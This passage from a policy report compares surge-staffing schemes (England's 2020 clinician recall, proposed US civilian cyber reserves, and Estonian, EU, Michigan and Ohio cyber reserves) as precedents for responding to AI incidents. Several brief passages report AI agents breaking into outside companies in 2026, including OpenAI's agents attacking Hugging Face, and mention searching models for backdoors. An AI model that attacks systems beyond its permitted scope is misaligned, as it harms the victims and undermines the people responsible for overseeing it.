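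The word "deployed" misled people outside the scheme. On 14 April, MDDUS told doctors in *Significant response in plea to retired NHS staff* (2020) that nearly 5,000 former staff were back on the front line in England. Nursing in Practice later reported the National Audit Office's count of 8,050 returners deployed by the end of April. Both figures probably used the scheme's definition, which counted names that employers had received. Months later NHS England could find only 2,140 people in jobs, and some of those worked in contact tracing or social care. That total grew to over 4,000, including people who gave vaccinations, according to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS*.

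There is no final figure for how many doctors returned to work. The GMC did not record it, and Whately (2021), in *Doctors*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, acknowledged that the health department did not know either. The GMC received concerns about 250 temporarily registered doctors between March 2020 and June 2022, against 11,474 concerns about all other doctors. Nobody can calculate a rate for the returners without knowing how many of them saw patients, so the low number is not necessarily reassuring.

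### Too little demand, or the wrong skills

NHS England said it needed fewer returners than it had expected because hospitals coped with the first wave. The National Audit Office's *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19* (2020) supports this explanation on beds. Hospitals postponed operations and discharged patients, and the number of beds available for COVID-19 rose from 12,600 on 17 March to 53,700 on 12 April. COVID-19 patients filled 29 per cent of these beds on 7 April. Attendances at major emergency departments in April were 48 per cent lower than a year earlier.

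Hospitals with spare beds can still lack intensive-care nurses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, published in March 2026, found that recruitment and returning retirees had not supplied enough critical-care staff. Intensive care normally has one nurse for each patient, but during the crisis one nurse could have up to four. Sickness worsened the shortage. The Independent's *Bid to boost nurse staffing in hospitals ahead of coronavirus failed* put the net loss at the equivalent of 3,694 full-time nurses, after counting those who had returned.

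There was demand for particular skills, but the scheme was not designed to find them. NHS England's nursing review found that the effort had aimed for as many nurses as possible. The survey recorded skills so poorly that regional teams had to interview people again, and nobody picked out returners with critical-care experience when critical care was busiest. Among the doctors, RCSEd counted 403 in anaesthetics and intensive care, fewer than the 487 in psychiatry, and could not determine the specialty of another 2,771.

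The regional distribution of nurses also matched demand poorly. London had the most COVID-19 patients in April, but its regional team received only 7 per cent of the nurses the scheme passed on. By early May, the pressure was greatest in the North West.

Managers disagreed about how much of the shortfall was due to low demand. Some national officials told the review that hospitals had stopped needing people. Nursing leaders in hospitals and community services said they would have hired more returners if they had known more about them. According to RCSEd, the trusts' human-resources directors said they needed no extra staff and had no money to pay them. These accounts can be reconciled, because the directors were talking about doctors in June, after the first peak, while a nursing director could have had an understaffed ward in April.

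### Checks that outlasted the peak

The scheme's slowness helps explain why so few people arrived in April, which low demand in June cannot. After someone completed the survey, the scheme took 26.5 days on average to send their details to a hospital. If a nurse joined the register and filled in the survey on its opening day, 27 March, a trust would on that average have received her details on about 22 April. The number of COVID-19 patients in English hospitals had peaked in the week of 6 April. The delay alone was therefore enough to make the typical returner late for the first wave, even before a hospital had drawn up a contract or arranged training.

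The delay came partly from the volume of work, since Capita had to start quickly and process several professions at once, and partly from paperwork designed for permanent staff. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), reported that returning staff had to complete 19 forms until NHS England dropped six, including proof of training in fire safety and conflict resolution. NHS England could presumably have dropped those six in March 2020.

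Responsibility for returning clinicians was also split. The GMC registered doctors but had no say in where they worked, and Massey recalled that complaints from doctors who had not been deployed were a constant theme. The nursing review could not establish who was supposed to keep in touch with returners, and local nursing leaders did not seem to know that the job had passed to them.

### Age, rusty skills and hospitals under strain

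COVID-19 was most dangerous to older people, and most retirees are older. RCSEd found that about 45 per cent of the returning doctors were over 60. Many could still help by telephone, and the scheme asked doctors whether they would work face to face or only remotely. It sent GPs to the COVID-19 service of the NHS 111 line. Intensive care, however, needed people at the bedside. It is uncertain how many stayed away because of the risk, as Binyon lists reasons for withdrawing but gives no numbers.

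In the NMC's first survey of its temporary register, reported by Nursing in Practice, 28 per cent of respondents had started practising, compared with only 6 per cent of those who had been off the permanent register for four or five years. Outdated skills may explain the difference, but so may the NMC's restrictions on this group and the fact that it invited them later.

Some returners who reached the wards found the work too much, and a few left because they felt overwhelmed. Several who came through NHS Professionals, an agency that supplies temporary staff, told the nursing review that colleagues did not know they were returners and gave them a normal load of patients. Some had half a day or a day of training, and others had none. Supporting a returner properly takes an experienced nurse's time, and hospitals had few experienced nurses to spare in April 2020.

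### Who did fill the gaps

Most of the extra nurses on COVID-19 wards already worked at the same hospital. Eleven directors of nursing told the review that they had moved up to a quarter of their staff, and that these moves supplied over 75 per cent of the increase in registered nurses in COVID-19 areas. The sample is small, but the wider focus groups agreed. Redeployment depended on cancelling operations, which hospitals could not do to the same extent again, and it left other wards short of staff.

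A prior connection to a trust seems to have mattered a great deal, judging by NHS Professionals' figures. Trusts had already approved 7,153 nurses, midwives and healthcare assistants on the agency's books, typically former employees who were keen to help. Of these, 4,866 were deployed, and the agency booked 134,458 shifts for them, or about 28 each. Another 9,236 people came forward without such a link. The agency found 4,224 of them ready for work and matched 3,630 to a trust. Of those ready for work, 3,001 had no permanent health service post and were not known to any trust, and the agency booked only 18,196 shifts for them, or about six each. The two groups differed in other ways, since people who had left recently probably had fresher skills as well as better contacts, but the 3,001 newcomers had all passed screening.

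Student nurses also did better than retirees. Universities put them forward, and by 3 July employers had matched 94 per cent of these volunteers and 76 per cent had started. That was about half of the roughly 42,000 second- and third-year nursing students in England. Most began after the April peak, and none counted as a registered nurse, so they did not solve the intensive-care problem either. But their universities already knew them and what they could do, and had dealt with the same hospitals for years.

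### What returners said

Most of the nursing review's evidence came from managers, and it held no focus groups with former nurses on the temporary register. The regulators' surveys and press interviews provide some of the missing evidence. In the NMC's 2020 survey, 56 per cent of respondents had neither started work nor received an offer. Another 28 per cent were practising, but this figure overstates how many people came back because it includes overseas nurses on the same register. According to the NMC, 92 per cent of the overseas applicants were practising, probably because many already had health service jobs while they waited for their examination.

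A recurring complaint was that volunteers heard nothing back. A former hospital consultant told HSJ, a magazine for health managers, that dealing with the GMC had been quick and easy, but that after NHS England sent a form about skills and availability, no reply ever came. A year later, RCNi's *Hundreds of nurses who joined emergency register never contacted* reported the same problem from the NMC's 2021 survey. More encouragingly, about 46 per cent of respondents to that survey were still working. They had most often helped with vaccination, which required only a short training course and offered a long run of predictable shifts.

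GPs had a similar experience. Merrifield's *One in six GP Covid returners ‘would consider staying on’* reports the results of a GMC survey from October and November 2020. Only a quarter of the 3,745 GPs who replied had worked or received an offer. John Hughes, who chaired a campaign group for GPs, said that the GMC had put people on the register without asking them and that many did not feel able to work again.

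Returners' willingness to serve also faded with time. In the summer of 2020, about half of returners across the professions were interested in staying on in some capacity. By late autumn, only 3 per cent of the surveyed GPs thought they were highly likely to restore their routine registration, and another 14 per cent thought it possible. These figures are only a rough guide to the decline, because the questions and the mix of professions differed. Months without a call probably made returners less willing. In August 2020, the South West of England alone had some 1,600 people ready to deploy whom no local employer had taken on, according to NHS SCW, a health service support unit.

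### New York and the American licensing waivers

In spring 2020, American states relaxed their licensing rules for clinicians from other states, and a growing number did the same for retired clinicians. *Just when I thought I was out, they pull me back in*, an article on older physicians in the pandemic, describes how the rules for retired clinicians varied. Some states restored licences free of charge and without the usual continuing education. A few asked for recent practice, while others accepted anyone who had ever practised. More cautious states issued licences only for the length of the pandemic, or required the returning doctor to work under a supervisor with an active licence.

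New York made the best-known appeal in March 2020, when its governor, Andrew Cuomo, asked retired and other health workers to volunteer. Tens of thousands signed up. Like the British registers, that total counts offers of help and doesn't show how many people treated a patient. Similarly, a waiver removes a legal barrier but doesn't give a hospital a reason to hire someone it doesn't know.

*The COVID-19 Army* describes a smaller effort that is easier to follow. At New York University's hospitals, 272 faculty physicians from other departments and clinics volunteered for COVID-19 teams. Organisers surveyed them as they finished their rotations, and 183 replied. These respondents had been in practice for about seven years on average, and 111 of them had worked as extra hospital doctors, in roles including those that junior staff usually fill. The volunteers were not retired, and the university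 already employed them, so it did not need to establish who they were and could give them work below their usual rank where their specialty did not fit.

### What England kept

England's temporary arrangements outlasted the emergency. In 2022 ministers kept the doctors' temporary registration open to help with the backlog of patients, and the GMC ended it on 13 March 2024, according to its *Closing temporary emergency registration*. The legal power to grant temporary registration remains, and Massey considers it sufficient for another emergency.

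The health service also set up NHS Reserves, through which local employers recruit and train people in advance and call on them when services are busy. This is much closer to a reserve corps than the 2020 recall was. Putting local employers in charge follows the nursing review's main lesson. Local nursing leaders overwhelmingly told the review that they would have hired more returners, and treated them better, if they had run the process themselves.

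NHS Reserves has not resolved how to staff a surge. In March 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that all four UK governments plan for a surge in urgent and emergency care, including the number and type of staff and how to recruit and train them, and that they publish the plans and review them every three years. By August, the inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* still listed no response from any of the governments.

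### Where the comparison with AI fails

Recalling people who have left the field would work less well for AI specialists than for nurses, because knowledge of AI goes out of date faster. Nursing changes slowly enough that the NMC let people return without restrictions for up to three years after they had left, though a nurse loses some confidence in that time. A machine-learning researcher who stopped work at the end of 2023 would lack much of the relevant knowledge, including first-hand experience of the AI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 and of the methods that investigators used to question them.

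Some skills go out of date more slowly. A retired cryptographer can still check a proof, and a retired incident manager can still run a response team, a non-technical job that O'Brien and colleagues found hard to fill at short notice. Retirees could be worth having on a roster for these roles. But the best people to diagnose a current model are those who work on current models, and nearly all of them are still employed.

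This makes the hospitals' redeployment of their own staff a better precedent than the recall of retirees. The hospitals succeeded because the same employer controlled both jobs and could cancel operations to free staff. A government has no such control over an engineer at an AI company, who, unlike a retired nurse, would need an employer's permission to serve. The government would therefore have to agree with employers beforehand on who could leave, for how long and what work would stop.

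An AI incident might also need far fewer people. England used a central survey and a contractor because it had to sort thousands of returners. If an AI incident needed only ten or twenty specialists, permanent staff could know each of them by name and have already worked with them on an exercise. England's returners mostly lacked this prior acquaintance.

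## The civilian cyber reserve proposed in the United States

In March 2020, two American commissions proposed reserves of computer-security experts. One wanted to recruit people who had worked for the government, so that agencies would be calling up former colleagues. Few members of Congress openly opposed the idea, but almost three years passed before either chamber approved a bill devoted to it.

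### What the two commissions asked for

The National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service recommended a pilot "Federal Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve". The commission reasoned that agencies could call up experts when they needed them most and, by recruiting people who had left government service, get more use out of skills that taxpayers had paid to develop. *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), a report on a later bill by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, quotes this reasoning.

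The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), which Congress had asked for a strategy against serious cyberattacks, was more cautious. Its recommendation 6.1.7 concerns a military cyber reserve, although some later accounts credit the commission with the civilian reserve as well. The recommendation asked only that Congress ask the Defense Department to assess whether a military reserve was needed and what form it might take.

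The Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed an assessment of a military reserve, but this is easily mistaken for a proposal for a civilian one because the commission wanted the department to consider recruiting civilians with no military experience and to look at unusual models such as a retainer. Its September 2020 workforce paper, *Growing a Stronger Federal Cyber Workforce*, repeated the request and suggested a "strategic cyber reserve" whose members would serve on particular projects when their skills were needed, instead of training at regular weekends. Such a reserve would closely resemble a civilian one except in its legal status. In its report, the Senate committee then described its bill as modelled on the recommendations of both commissions, although it correctly described the Solarium proposal as an assessment of a military reserve.

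The workforce paper discusses how to improve the armed forces, but it also contains a good argument for using civilians. The military excludes or deters people for reasons that have little to do with whether they can diagnose a compromised network or AI model. Its medical rules can exclude a top security professional for asthma, a nut allergy or depression within the past three years. In 2012 the services disqualified about 19 per cent of applicants for active duty on medical grounds. Almost everyone who joins starts at the lowest ranks, which puts off experienced people. The commission also worried that 15 years of frequent deployments had made the reserves and the National Guard less attractive to people from unusual backgrounds.

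### The bill the Senate passed

Senators Jacky Rosen and Marsha Blackburn introduced the first bill, S. 1324, in April 2021. The Homeland Security committee then replaced the whole text. The U.S. Senate's *Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Act* (2022) contains both versions, which differ greatly.

| | As introduced, April 2021 | As passed by the Senate, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Departments of Homeland Security and Defense | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) only |
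| Previous work required | Federal government or uniformed services | The same, or work for a federal contractor or a state, local, tribal or territorial government |
| Reason for activation | Cybersecurity needs related to national security | A "significant incident" |
| People serving at once | No limit | 30 |
| Length of appointment | Up to six months | Up to six months, then a gap of at least 60 days |
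| Security clearance costs | Original sponsor pays to maintain the clearance | CISA pays to sponsor a clearance where the work needs one |
| GAO evaluation | Within five years | Within three years |
| End of pilot | After six years | After four years |
| Money | Whatever sums were necessary | No additional funds |

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends federal civilian networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. Under the revised bill, it would choose reservists, vet them and sign an agreement with each one setting out both sides' obligations. The reservists would then keep their ordinary jobs and would not count as federal employees. If an incident caused or was likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety, CISA's director could appoint them to temporary posts without the usual competition. The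 director would have to notify Congress of each activation.

Reservists would return to their old jobs with at least the protection that military reservists have. Employers would have to give them the pay, benefits and seniority they would have had without leaving. The bill also required CISA to screen people before each appointment for "any topic or product" that would create a conflict of interest, and required reservists to report conflicts that arose later.

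This design avoids some of the trouble England had with its retired clinicians, since CISA would vet members before it needed them. It also gives priority to people who have worked in the executive branch or the uniformed services. They would know how an agency works, and some might have held a clearance. But the design requires prior public service, which would be a serious weakness in an AI reserve. A researcher who had only worked for private AI companies would be ineligible, unless one of those jobs had been as a federal contractor.

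The committee also dropped a provision from the first version that let agencies create two groups of reservists, one required to respond when called and one free to decline, with different benefits for each. Agencies could also have recovered pay or benefits from people who failed to respond. The revised bill left penalties for CISA to study. A roster of 30 members who must respond is far more useful than a roster of 30 who may refuse. If only about two in five could come, roughly what the federal disaster medical teams allow for, CISA would need about 75 members to fill its 30 posts.

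CISA would have had 60 days to begin a study of pay, recruitment, training and conflicts of interest for the new reserve, and another year to give Congress a plan. It could not have started the pilot until then.

The Senate passed the bill on 20 December 2022 by unanimous consent, a procedure used when no senator objects (Congressional Record, *Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Act*, 2022). That Congress ended two weeks later, and bills that had not become law by then lapsed.

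### What thirty reservists would cost

Rosen and Blackburn tried again in March 2023 with two bills, one for each department. *Blackburn, Rosen Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Strengthen Federal Response to Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2023) describes them as a single package. The Homeland Security bill, S. 885, was very similar to the one the Senate had passed. Membership was voluntary and by invitation, and the limit was still 30 people for up to six months. The committee approved it in May by 10 votes to 1, with Senator Rand Paul against, and sent it to the full Senate in September.

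In a cost estimate published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the reserve to begin operating in 2025 and to cost $65 million by 2028. Of this, $55 million would pay and equip the reservists, at about $440,000 a year for each post, with roughly half for salary and benefits and the rest for network sensors, other equipment and software. The remaining $10 million would pay for ten permanent employees to run recruitment, training, logistics and clearances.

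These figures depend on CBO's odd assumption that CISA would keep all 30 posts filled throughout the year. Because no appointment could last more than six months, CISA would need at least 60 reservists a year, and the "reserve" would in practice be a rotating team of temporary staff. CBO acknowledged the uncertainty, since the bill gave CISA wide latitude over when to activate people.

A reserve that the government used only in emergencies would have a very different budget, because most of the personnel spending would go toward keeping the roster ready. On CBO's figures, paying 30 people called up for one month would cost about $550,000. The ten permanent staff would cost $2 million or more every year, even without an emergency. An agency that budgeted only for call-ups would have nobody to recruit reservists or arrange their clearances.

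S. 885 authorised no additional money. With all 30 posts filled, CISA would have needed $17 million to $19 million a year from 2026 to 2028. Without a larger budget, it would have had to take that money from other work.

### The Defense Department's pilot and the studies

Supporters also tried to create a reserve through the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which therefore attracts proposals that might not pass alone. In 2020, Representative Chrissy Houlahan proposed adding the civilian pilot to the fiscal year 2021 bill. The House Armed Services Committee declined because it wanted more time to review it, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House Armed Services seeks more study of ‘civilian cyber reserve’*. In its version, the Senate instead asked for an evaluation of reserve options that could provide surge capacity, according to C4ISRNET's *House bill charges Guard Reserve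 forces with defending the nation in cyberspace* (2020). The final act required a study comparing reserve models.

Representative Jimmy Panetta proposed a pilot at US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, in an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2021) published that September. The following year, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a four-year Army pilot in its defence bill, which would have let the Army appoint up to 50 civilians to temporary posts supporting Cyber Command. According to *FY2023 NDAA* (Kamarck and Theohary, 2023), the final act replaced the pilot with another study, this time by an independent research organisation.

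The second study was partly a response to the department's failure to deliver the first, which had been due in September 2022. The act barred the department's policy office from spending more than 75 per cent of its 2023 money until the armed services committees received the overdue report.

According to Federal News Network, the second study was meant to establish whether enough people with the right skills would want to serve, how the department could find them and how it would handle their clearances. It also covered the possibility that reservists might serve for up to 365 days, much longer than the six months in the CISA bill, and help other agencies. England's experience in 2020 shows why the question about willingness deserved an answer first. A small pilot would probably have answered it better than a report could, because people's willingness to join a reserve that doesn't exist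 is a poor guide to whether they will leave their jobs when called up.

The 2023 package revived the Army pilot as S. 903, which directed the Army to set up a civilian reserve for Cyber Command, with posts lasting up to 180 days (Bill Sponsor). In July, Rosen also offered the CISA reserve as an amendment to the next defence bill (Congressional Record, 2023). This was a reasonable tactic, since the defence bill was almost certain to pass and the previous bill had run out of time.

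A later proposal, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) in May 2024, would have let the military services accept unpaid help from civilian cybersecurity experts in training their personnel. It would have given the Marine Corps Cyber Auxiliary a firmer legal basis and let the other services create similar programmes. The volunteers' teaching would help personnel prepare for an incident, but the arrangement would not ensure that anyone came to help during one. A year later, senators asked how the Defense Department could make better use of its existing military reservists in the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out Cyber Command's operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate bill calls for tighter reserve component inclusion in cyber mission force* (2025).

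### A reserve for digital skills in general

In 2021 a third commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, broadened the idea beyond cybersecurity by proposing a National Reserve Digital Corps. A bill for a National Digital Reserve Corps followed, and Representative Tony Gonzales offered it as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2024 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-36*, 2024).

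The amendment would have added a chapter on the corps to title 5 of the U.S. Code, which governs federal employment. It had the same basic arrangement as the CISA bill, distinguishing reservists in general from "active reservists", who hold a government position. It also provided for assignments and for reservists' continuing education, which would be particularly valuable for AI specialists. The cyber bills treated continuing education only as training for CISA to plan. The proposals for a dedicated AI reserve that began in 2025 cover a narrower subject than this corps, but their purpose is closer to that of the CISA bill because they concern emergencies.

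### Why progress was slow

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had warned in its workforce paper that many congressional committees claim authority over the cyber workforce, which keeps bills from gaining wide support. The history of S. 1324 partly fits this warning. The original bill covered two departments that answer to different committees. The Homeland Security committee removed the Defense Department from the bill, and in 2023 the sponsors split the proposal into two bills.

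But divided authority cannot explain all of the delay. The Homeland Security committee approved its version of S. 1324 in July 2021 but did not formally report it to the Senate until April 2022. The Senate then took almost eight months to pass a bill that nobody objected to. Both delays came after the committee had removed the Defense Department from the bill, so they look more like the result of low priority than of a dispute over jurisdiction.

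Another possible reason is the fear that a reserve would take experts away from companies that need them. Employers in critical infrastructure told the Solarium commission that they might lose reservists during a crisis, when they needed them most. The commission thought the effect would be limited, because reservists are a small part of the private workforce. CBO likewise estimated that the cost to employers of protecting reservists' jobs would be small, since only 30 people could serve at once. The worry may have helped keep the proposals small, but it is a weak reason to reject a reserve of that size.

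The objection that a reserve could leave employers short of staff would be stronger against an AI reserve. The workforce paper counted about 52,000 cybersecurity workers in the public sector alone, whereas frontier AI companies employ only hundreds of safety and security researchers. Taking 30 of them for six months could leave a company short-staffed during an incident that affected its own models. An AI reserve could reduce this risk by calling people up for days or weeks and limiting how many it took from any one team.

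Congress already had an alternative to a civilian reserve in the National Guard. Every state's Guard had formed a dedicated cyber unit by the time Congress was considering the 2021 defence bill, according to StateScoop, and these units helped with ransomware attacks and election security. The bill proposed giving them a larger role in the national plan for cyber incidents and creating a pilot in which they could help other states remotely. A 2017 RAND study cited by Kamarck and Theohary found that more than 10,000 military reservists had cyber expertise or could acquire it through civilian training.

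Overlap with existing reserves seems a plausible reason for legislators to have hesitated, particularly over the Army pilot, but there is little direct evidence that it changed any votes. The civilian bills excluded members of the Selected Reserve, the part of the military reserves and National Guard that trains regularly, so a civilian reserve would have added new people. It could also have enrolled people whom the military would not accept. The overlap matters less for AI, because experience with ransomware and election systems does not qualify someone to look for a backdoor in a model.

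Weak demand from the agencies is the best-supported explanation on the military side. The Defense Department did not produce the first study on time, even though Congress had required it by law. The department may have been overloaded rather than opposed, since Congress had ordered many other reports on cyber personnel, but a department that badly wanted a reserve would have had good reason to finish that report first.

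There is less evidence about CISA. Nothing suggests that the agency opposed the reserve, but the bills gave it little reason to campaign for it. They allowed a pilot without requiring one, added planning and reporting duties, and provided no new money. CISA would have had to weigh 30 temporary posts against permanent staff it could use every day.

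## Cyber reserves that operate in Europe and in American states

Estonia and a few American states built cyber reserves while Congress was still debating one, and the European Union has since followed. Estonia and the states enrol individuals, much as the Senate's bill would have done. The EU signs contracts with security companies in advance and calls on their employees when an incident occurs.

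| Reserve | Who responds | Who decides to send them | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Defence Unit, Estonia | Volunteers in a national defence organisation | The organisation's commander, at a public authority's request | Expenses only |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Employees of companies under contract | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Fees from the EU budget |
| Cyber Civilian Corps, Michigan | Volunteers under contract with the state | The state's technology department | None for their time |
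| Ohio Cyber Reserve | Civilians under the state's military commander | The governor | Pay while on state duty |

### Estonia's volunteers

In the spring of 2007, cyberattacks hit Estonia's information systems during street riots. The country coped partly because its specialists already knew one another. A year earlier, the largest banks and telecommunications companies had signed an agreement with the economics ministry to improve computer security together. In September 2007, Ülo Jaaksoo, head of the software company Cybernetica, proposed a permanent volunteer force. Informal units formed in Tallinn and Tartu in 2009, and the government established the Cyber Defence Unit in January 2011.

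This history comes from *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League* (Kaska, Osula and Stinissen, 2013), a study by a NATO research centre. Estonia's defence ministry asked for the study because it wanted other countries to copy the model, but the researchers were frank about its weaknesses.

The unit belongs to the Estonian Defence League, an armed volunteer organisation that dates from 1918. The League had more than 22,500 members in 2013, including its women's and youth organisations, but it did not publish the size of the cyber unit. *The Estonian Defence League Act* (2013), passed by Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, gives the League several duties, including helping to ensure cyber security under the direction of a competent authority. Since July 2024, the League has had the powers of whichever authority calls it in, within the limits of the task.

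An applicant must be an Estonian citizen aged 18 or over. Under the rules that Kaska and colleagues describe, two existing members recommend the applicant and accept moral responsibility for the choice, and the unit runs a background check. The unit also takes lawyers, policy specialists and teachers whose work bears on cyber security. In 2013 the League applied the same health rules to programmers as to everyone else, and Kaska and colleagues thought some of these could needlessly keep out good people. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission made a similar complaint about the American military. The League has since relaxed at least its paperwork, and now accepts a valid driving licence as proof for duties that require a medical examination.

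Members may decline a duty for a good reason, and the League may not punish them for it. Once they start a duty, they must follow lawful orders. The person who gives an order is liable for its consequences, which protects a volunteer who damages a system while following instructions. However, a member who carries out an unlawful order remains responsible for it.

### What the unit has done

Much of the unit's early work was preventive. Members provided software that screened school computers for malware, and helped install the national electronic voting system and test its security. They gave eight seminars for government institutions in 2011 and 2012. They also took part in Locked Shields, the NATO centre's annual cyber-defence exercise, and Spring Storm, the Estonian armed forces' annual exercise.

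Kaska and colleagues examined draft rules for using the unit in emergencies. The authority responsible for an incident could call the unit only if it could not do the work in time and had no other means. It would send the League's commander a request stating the purpose, the tasks and the likely duration. The commander would then weigh the danger against the cost and the number of suitable members available. A private company had to go through an authority such as the Information System Authority (RIA), which runs Estonia's civilian cyber defence, and the authority would first consider whether it could handle the problem itself.

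RIA can now call on a wider cyber reserve, which Estonia created in 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030*. The reserve combines RIA's own experts with staff from other state IT agencies and members of the League's unit. RIA had activated it three times by February 2025, according to *Estonia's cybersecurity starts with you* by Auväärt, who directs RIA's national cyber security centre. Auväärt does not name the incidents, say how long the experts took to arrive or say whether any League volunteers were among them, so the three activations do not show how well volunteers perform in an emergency.

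RIA rarely activates the reserve. The Government Office of Estonia's *Cyber threats* counts 3,314 incidents with an impact in 2023 and 6,515 in 2024, so RIA activated the reserve for fewer than one in 3,000 of them. Most of the incidents were phishing and fraud, for which nobody would call a reserve. Still, a government that bases its plans for an AI reserve on Estonia's experience should expect to spend far more time keeping people ready than deploying them.

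RIA fills some of that time with exercises. RIA's *‘In the worst case, we could be without electricity for days’* describes one from 2025 that resembles the power grid scenario O'Brien and colleagues wrote for AI. In the exercise, an attacker appeared to have entered the computers of Elering, which runs Estonia's electricity transmission network, and might have been able to reach the grid's controls. Nearly 200 people from about ten organisations took part, including ministries and members of the reserve, which by then had more than 100 experts from public bodies and private companies. They had to decide in real time how much risk of a power cut to accept to protect the system.

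Including ministries is good because officials as well as engineers have to make that decision. An AI version would also need to include the model's developer, because a team that had practised only with the grid operator would meet the developer for the first time during the emergency.

### The weaknesses the researchers found

The most serious gap in 2013 was in the protection of business secrets. A company under attack has to show the people helping it how its network is built and where it is weak, and Estonian companies usually treat this information as confidential. Neither the League's act nor the draft rules required members to protect it. The criminal law covered only people who learned a secret through their professional or official duties and then disclosed it for commercial purposes or to cause damage. A company could ask for a non-disclosure agreement but might not have time to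 negotiate one during an attack. Kaska and colleagues warned that companies might therefore decide not to call the unit, and suggested a standing duty of confidentiality.

Government systems posed a similar problem because volunteers needed a security clearance to see some of the information about them, and getting one took three months or more. The researchers proposed that enough members volunteer for clearance in advance. They saw little added risk, since the owner of a system would still decide what each person needed to see.

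Availability is harder to fix, because a good security engineer at a bank will be busy there when a national attack begins. The League could sign agreements with employers, but Kaska and colleagues expected any sensible employer to insist on an exception for unforeseeable crises, which is when the government would want the engineer. They suggested stronger legal guarantees for members and employers during a crisis. They also noticed a contradiction in the draft rules. The unit was supposed only to supplement the authorities, but an authority could call it only when nobody else could do the job, so there might be no replacement if the members failed to come.

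The researchers did not conclude that the model had failed. They thought its daily value lay in training and in members' personal contacts, because security specialists share information most readily with people they trust. This is a fair defence of the unit, and it fits what happened in 2007. But it is a more modest claim than most governments would make for a reserve, since it treats those contacts as the dependable benefit and the call-up as a bonus.

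### The European Union's contracts with companies

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a pool of services that the EU buys in advance from companies, and it has no volunteers. The Cyber Solidarity Act (Regulation 2025/38), in force since February 2025, created it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the purchasing and assesses requests for help. MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (August 2025) reported that the reserve was due to start work by the end of 2025.

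The companies are managed security service providers, which are paid to monitor and defend other organisations' computer systems. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that every company selected has passed a check that it is ultimately controlled by EU member states, their nationals, or owners from a list of other eligible countries. The check guards against a hostile government buying a provider to gain a role in Europe's emergency response, but it would not reveal that a provider also worked for the company whose failure it was investigating.

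National cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams can request help from the reserve for their countries, and a central team, CERT-EU, can request it for the EU's own institutions. Some countries outside the EU can also apply if they take part in the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the reserve. Ukraine has joined them, according to The Brussels Times' *Ukraine gains EU cyber shield for large-scale attacks amid escalating threats*. The European Commission notes that the help can go to organisations in critical sectors such as health and energy. A hospital, for example, would ask its national authority, which would then apply to ENISA.

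The regulation gives ENISA up to 48 hours to answer a request from a member state or an EU institution, but that limit doesn't cover when the experts start work. ENISA's description of the reserve gives no example of an activation, so the design lacks even the thin record that Estonia has.

The EU reserve has a budget of €36 million over three years, or about €440,000 (roughly $520,000) a year for each of the 27 member states. That is somewhat more than the Congressional Budget Office's figure for one full-year post in the American cyber reserve. The EU budget can cover a small number of serious incidents, assuming most countries don't need help in the same year. A weakness in widely used software or a widely used AI model would break that assumption.

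The most original part of the scheme is that ENISA can convert reserved days into preparedness services if no incident requires the experts and the contract allows it. A company might then test a hospital's defences or rehearse an attack with its staff. This answers the complaint that a reserve wastes money in quiet years. However, a day spent on a test in October is no longer available for an emergency in December, so ENISA has to judge how late in the contract to keep days in reserve.

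### Volunteers in Michigan and Ohio

Michigan set up its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013. At first the state could deploy the volunteers only after the governor declared an emergency. The Cyber Civilian Corps Act of 2017 removed that condition. A local government, school, charity or business can now ask the state's technology department for help with an incident, and the department decides whether to deploy anyone.

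Each volunteer signs a contract with the department to protect confidential information about the state, its residents and the organisations that receive help, a duty Estonia's unit lacked in 2013. The contract also requires volunteers to avoid conflicts of interest in any deployment and to consent to background screening. In return, the act protects them from lawsuits over injury or damage if they stay within their authority and are not grossly negligent.

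Ohio chose a more military form. A 2019 law created the Ohio Cyber Reserve as a civilian force under the adjutant general, who also commands the state's National Guard. Members undergo a background check, and the governor can order them to state duty. Between emergencies, they help local governments find weaknesses in their systems. Members on duty serve the state for pay, which gives them a different legal position from Michigan's volunteers, who remain private citizens with a contract.

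Michigan's change of rule is relevant to an AI reserve because few of the AI incidents of 2026 would have led a governor or president to declare an emergency. In most of them, the damage was limited and came to light late. A reserve that could act only after such a declaration would probably not have been deployed at all that year. A department that can respond to an ordinary request has more chances to help, and its volunteers get more practice.

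### Where these designs fit an AI incident

All of these reserves are designed for victims that want help, which is reasonable when a town hall has ransomware on its computers. But in an AI incident, a company other than the victim may hold the evidence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a team from a state corps could have helped Hugging Face secure its servers, but it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn why the agents had attacked.

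Estonia's 2024 amendment partly solves this problem by giving the League the powers of the authority that calls it, so its members do not depend entirely on an invitation from the company. If that authority cannot compel a developer to open its records, the amendment would mainly settle disputes about whether a volunteer who arrives at the company counts as an official.

Confidentiality also matters more at an AI company than at a town hall. A volunteer could do some damage with a town's network diagram, but a researcher who examines a rival's model may learn how to build a better one, and a signed promise of secrecy cannot remove that knowledge. Michigan's requirement to check for conflicts in each deployment is therefore at least as important as its duty of secrecy. It is also more practical than a general ban, since someone who should not examine one company's model may be a good choice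 to examine another's. The EU's ownership check would need a similar addition covering each provider's customers and investors.

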